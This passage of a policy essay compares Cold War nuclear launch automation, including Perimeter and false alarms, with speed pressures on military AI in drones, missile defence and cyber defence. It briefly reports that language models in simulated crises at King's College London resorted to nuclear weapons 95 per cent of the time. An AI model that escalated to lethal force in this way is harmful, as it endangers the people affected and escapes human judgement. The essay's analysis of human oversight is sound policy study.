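This is the weakest premise, because both superpowers found other ways to relieve the time pressure. They put missiles on submarines, built satellites and radars that gave earlier warning, and set up backup command posts. They also divided the response into steps. American bombers could take off on a doubtful warning and come back. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how American officers could send up airborne command posts before anyone had consulted the president. The Soviet preliminary command prepared the system for a launch order without giving one. People could take each of these steps quickly because it was reversible.

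These remedies took years and a lot of money, so a poorer country with no reliable submarines may see automation as the affordable choice. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Modern War Institute reads this as possible interest in full automation. The statement could also mean standing orders to officers, which would be closer to Eisenhower's predelegation.

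Perimeter came closest to removing people from the launch decision, but speed may not have been the main reason. In a paper for the February roundtable, Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, calls Perimeter "an algorithmic form of pre-delegation". He argues that a state worried about losing its leaders can delegate launch authority to commanders or arrange a clear succession, as the United States did. The Soviet Union lacked a clear succession and trust between politicians and officers, so it turned to equipment. McGuire similarly said on ChinaTalk that Russia has such a system because it does not trust its own people to fire.

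Neither cites a Soviet document for this motive, but it fits reports that officers telephoned headquarters to confirm launch orders during exercises. If this explanation is right, the governments most likely to automate are those that distrust their own officers, not necessarily those with the least warning.

The United States adopted launch under attack even though it had submarines as an alternative and several of its own studies advised against relying on the option. Its plans left the president minutes to choose. In his chapter of the 2019 SIPRI volume, John Borrie compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and warning, the other is the response after a decision, and the bar between them is where people assess and decide. Both weights are already highly automated, and Borrie writes that they "should not touch".

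The American launch-on-warning option still left the decision to a human, but with only minutes to make it. AI that assesses warnings would reduce the human role further, at the warning stage, even if no government gave software any authority to launch. Depp and Scharre (2024) therefore argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that a human in the loop is not enough. They give the example of a program that detects a missile being fueled. An officer told that the missile is "fueling" might ask for more evidence, but might simply accept the program's conclusion if told that it is "preparing to launch".

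Depp and Scharre also suggest using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, just as the United States checks satellite warnings against radar. The NORAD alarms of 1980 showed that such a comparison helps only if the two sources fail independently. Two programs that learned from the same few recorded launches could make the same mistake.

### Luck and the cases that survived

The clean record may owe something to luck. Suppose there were ten serious alarms in the Cold War, and each had the same chance of causing a nuclear war, either 1 per cent or 10 per cent. The probability of getting through all ten without a war would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, in the first case and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, in the second. Somebody who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the first at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.35), or about 72 per cent. The record is therefore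 some evidence that the safeguards worked, but not strong evidence.

The sample may also be biased. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone who could study these cases, historians would find a record without one whether the risk had been high or low. This objection is limited because some historians might have survived, but it is still a reason to give the record less weight than the calculation does. Secrecy adds another bias, because researchers know most about the incidents that governments chose to declassify or officers chose to describe.

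The incidents are better judged by how many further mistakes each would have needed to cause a war. The false alarm Petrov faced in 1983 would have needed several, which suggests that more than luck prevented one. But Chatham House stresses that he followed a "gut feeling", and Borrie doubts that officers who grew up with reliable phones and computers would be as suspicious of a machine as he was.

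On ChinaTalk, Vaddi responded to this worry by saying that nuclear states have since built systems whose safety does not depend on one person refusing to turn a key. This is a reasonable answer for rogue launches and faulty weapons, but a weaker one for a false warning that no part of the system identifies as false.

### What differs for AI in war

A president would make the decision to start a nuclear war once, and no one has experience of it. Armed forces using AI make thousands of smaller decisions and see the results, so they can learn more easily. An army that shoots at the wrong vehicle can find out why and change the software. It is also easier to give up human control gradually, because an army can go from checking each target to checking a sample, and then to checking none, without any single step seeming to hand control of the war to AI.

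The rewards for speed are also more tangible with AI than with nuclear weapons. Nobody has ever gained anything by launching a nuclear missile a few minutes sooner, so the advantage exists only in studies. A drone unit that finds and hits targets faster than its opponent gains an advantage immediately and repeatedly, and the opponent has to copy it or lose. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that Kendall, by then out of office, drew the conclusion in July 2026. He said that once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", "let the AI do it", though only if commanders can be confident that it is better. His condition matters because a fast system that often hits the wrong target may not provide the advantage he expects.

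AI also involves more parties. Two governments made most of the choices in the nuclear cases, and they kept the technology to themselves. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and participants in the February roundtable doubted that anyone could build an equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system for it. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gave one reason in a paper for the meeting. Only two isotopes can practically fuel the core of a nuclear weapon, so inspectors can account for them. Computing power is a much poorer measure of how dangerous an AI system is, because data, training methods and design also matter.

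Fear of disaster is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states want to limit a weapon when its perceived horror outweighs its military value, but they also need to be able to agree on clear limits. Nuclear weapons are horrifying and hard to use for ordinary military purposes, while autonomous drones are useful every day and do not threaten to destroy a country within hours. Panda adds that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" that shows everyone the danger at once.

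Conventional and nuclear decisions are still connected, because faster conventional fighting could make leaders face a nuclear choice sooner. SIPRI (2025) adds that a recommendation users cannot examine may bias them towards acting.

Finally, outsiders cannot see how autonomous a system is. An aircraft with air filters detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, and governments later used satellite images to count missile silos. But a software update can allow a drone that needed a person's approval to attack without it. The contrast with the Cold War is only partial, because governments verified limits on missiles but not on the procedures for using them, and autonomy in weapons is mostly a matter of procedure.

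Proposals that resemble de-alerting can be hard to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, calls for a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system may kill. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defences that have to react at once would be exempt. Applied to 10,000 targets in four weeks, the rule would add only about half an hour a day in total. Five seconds is enough time to notice an obvious mistake but not to investigate a doubtful target. A foreign government could not check whether the delay was switched on.

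### A missile salvo

Speed has displaced people most clearly in missile defence. Borrie found that until the 1980s both superpowers were reluctant to let machines take over important judgements, except in some situations, such as missile defence. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the American Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have long had fully automatic modes for threats that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop for lethal force.

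Suppose a warship's radar detects 20 missiles at a distance of 30 kilometres. The ship must fire its last interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact. An officer needs ten seconds to approve an action, a computer can fire every two seconds, and each interceptor destroys one missile. Missiles flying at 300 metres a second arrive after 100 seconds, which leaves 80 seconds to fire. At 1,000 metres a second they arrive after 30 seconds, which leaves ten.

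| What the officer does | Slower missiles stopped, out of 20 | Faster missiles stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every shot | 8 | 1 |
| Approves the defence once, after detection | 20 | 1 |
| Switches on automatic mode beforehand | 20 | 5 |

Against the slower missiles, a person can still make the decision, because one approval for the whole salvo works as well as full automation. Against the faster missiles, an officer who waits for the warning is too late, so a human decision can help only if it is made in advance, much like Eisenhower's permission to his air defence commanders. But even full automation stops only five of the 20, which is too few to save the ship.

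Other remedies work better. An aircraft that detected the faster missiles at 200 kilometres would give the ship 180 seconds to fire instead of ten, enough for an officer to approve the defence and for the computer to stop all 20. Warning satellites likewise gave American presidents more time. The nearest equivalent to a second-strike capability is a fleet that can survive a hit because it has decoys and spreads its weapons across many smaller ships. Commanders of such a fleet can risk holding fire when a contact might be an airliner.

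The earlier formula for a leader with Perimeter shows how much this matters. Shooting at once is better than waiting only if the chance that the threat is real is greater than C / [C + (1 − r) × V], where C is the harm of shooting down an airliner, V is the harm of losing the ship, and r is the chance that the ship survives a real attack if it holds fire. If the airliner carries 150 people, the ship has a crew of 300 and r is 0, the captain should fire only if the chance that the threat is real is above 33 per cent. If decoys and other defences raise r to 0.9, that threshold rises to 83 per cent.

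The equivalence is imperfect because a second-strike capability deters an attack by threatening punishment, whereas a dispersed fleet only makes the attack less rewarding. Dispersal also does not protect the crew of a ship that is hit. An interceptor fired by mistake can kill everyone on an airliner, but a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions, which helps to explain why governments accepted automatic defences and refused automatic retaliation. Depp and Scharre note that in the 1980s Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" even for strategic missile defences.

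Mistakes with such systems have already happened. An American warship shot down an Iran Air passenger jet, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. People were in the loop in both Patriot cases, but Depp and Scharre conclude that the operators did not understand the automation well enough to control it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents in the Texas National Security Review, argues that earlier choices by procurement officials and contractors created much of the danger and set operators up to fail. If so, a commander who wants human control must start with the design of the system, years before an operator has ten seconds to press a button.

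Speed pressure should be easier to manage in cyber defence, because a defender can often undo a repair. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a defender who sends every repair to a person for review will lose to an attacker whose AI can exploit a flaw in minutes. Software could instead disconnect a server or install a patch at once, and a person could reverse the action an hour later, as commanders could recall bombers. Backups that the attacker cannot reach would serve the same purpose as submarines, because an organisation that can restore its network does not need to strike back in a hurry. A counterattack on someone else's computers is harder to undo and gains little from speed, so people can keep that decision.

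### Whether leaders would hand over the choice

P. W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, argues in AI Frontiers that political leaders will never give up the decision to use nuclear weapons. He thinks they trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important choice of their lives, and that voters would punish any who tried. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests would probably not reveal a secret nuclear project, but they indicate where most of the effort goes.

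Vaddi's reason is that using a nuclear weapon is a political act. A computer might calculate which targets a strike would destroy, but a president would also have to judge whether the enemy's people would fight on. He adds that a government could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago, without AI, if it had wanted to decide that way.

Perimeter is the obvious objection, and another article in War on the Rocks uses it to argue that a country like Russia might automate nuclear use. Long's paper offers a motive that Singer overlooks. A leader who is sure of his own judgement but trusts no successor might want an AI copy of himself to decide after his death. This would appeal most to the leaders Singer considers least likely to delegate. No one knows whether a faithful copy could be built.

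*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries' beliefs about technical progress affect the risks they take with nuclear AI, so a government might automate too early because it overrates its own software or an opponent's. Results from current language models are discouraging. In simulated crises at King's College London, described by AI Frontiers, they resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Vaddi cautioned that war games can be contrived to produce such outcomes. The figure also doesn't show what a system built for the purpose would do.

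Singer is probably right about most leaders and the launch decision. But his argument depends on the importance of that decision, and no president will insist on personally approving each drone strike or network repair. Leaders don't have the same political instinct to protect these decisions, where the gains from speed are greatest.

Arms control would have to supply some of the missing restraint. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some writers see nuclear agreements as a useful guide for AI, while others think they distract from what is new about it. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in international law, takes a middle position. He concludes from nuclear history that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can get agreements started. But he also concludes that many military uses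 of AI will remain vulnerable to the "normal accidents" that Sagan found in nuclear command, which makes assurances of meaningful human control "largely inadequate".

The nuclear cases support Maas on this point, since the officers who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had separate evidence as well as authority. The cases also suggest that governments accept limits most readily when they have to give up little. Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) described modest progress on human control of nuclear weapons. It also found that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis and military operations. The nuclear pledges do not cover most of that work.
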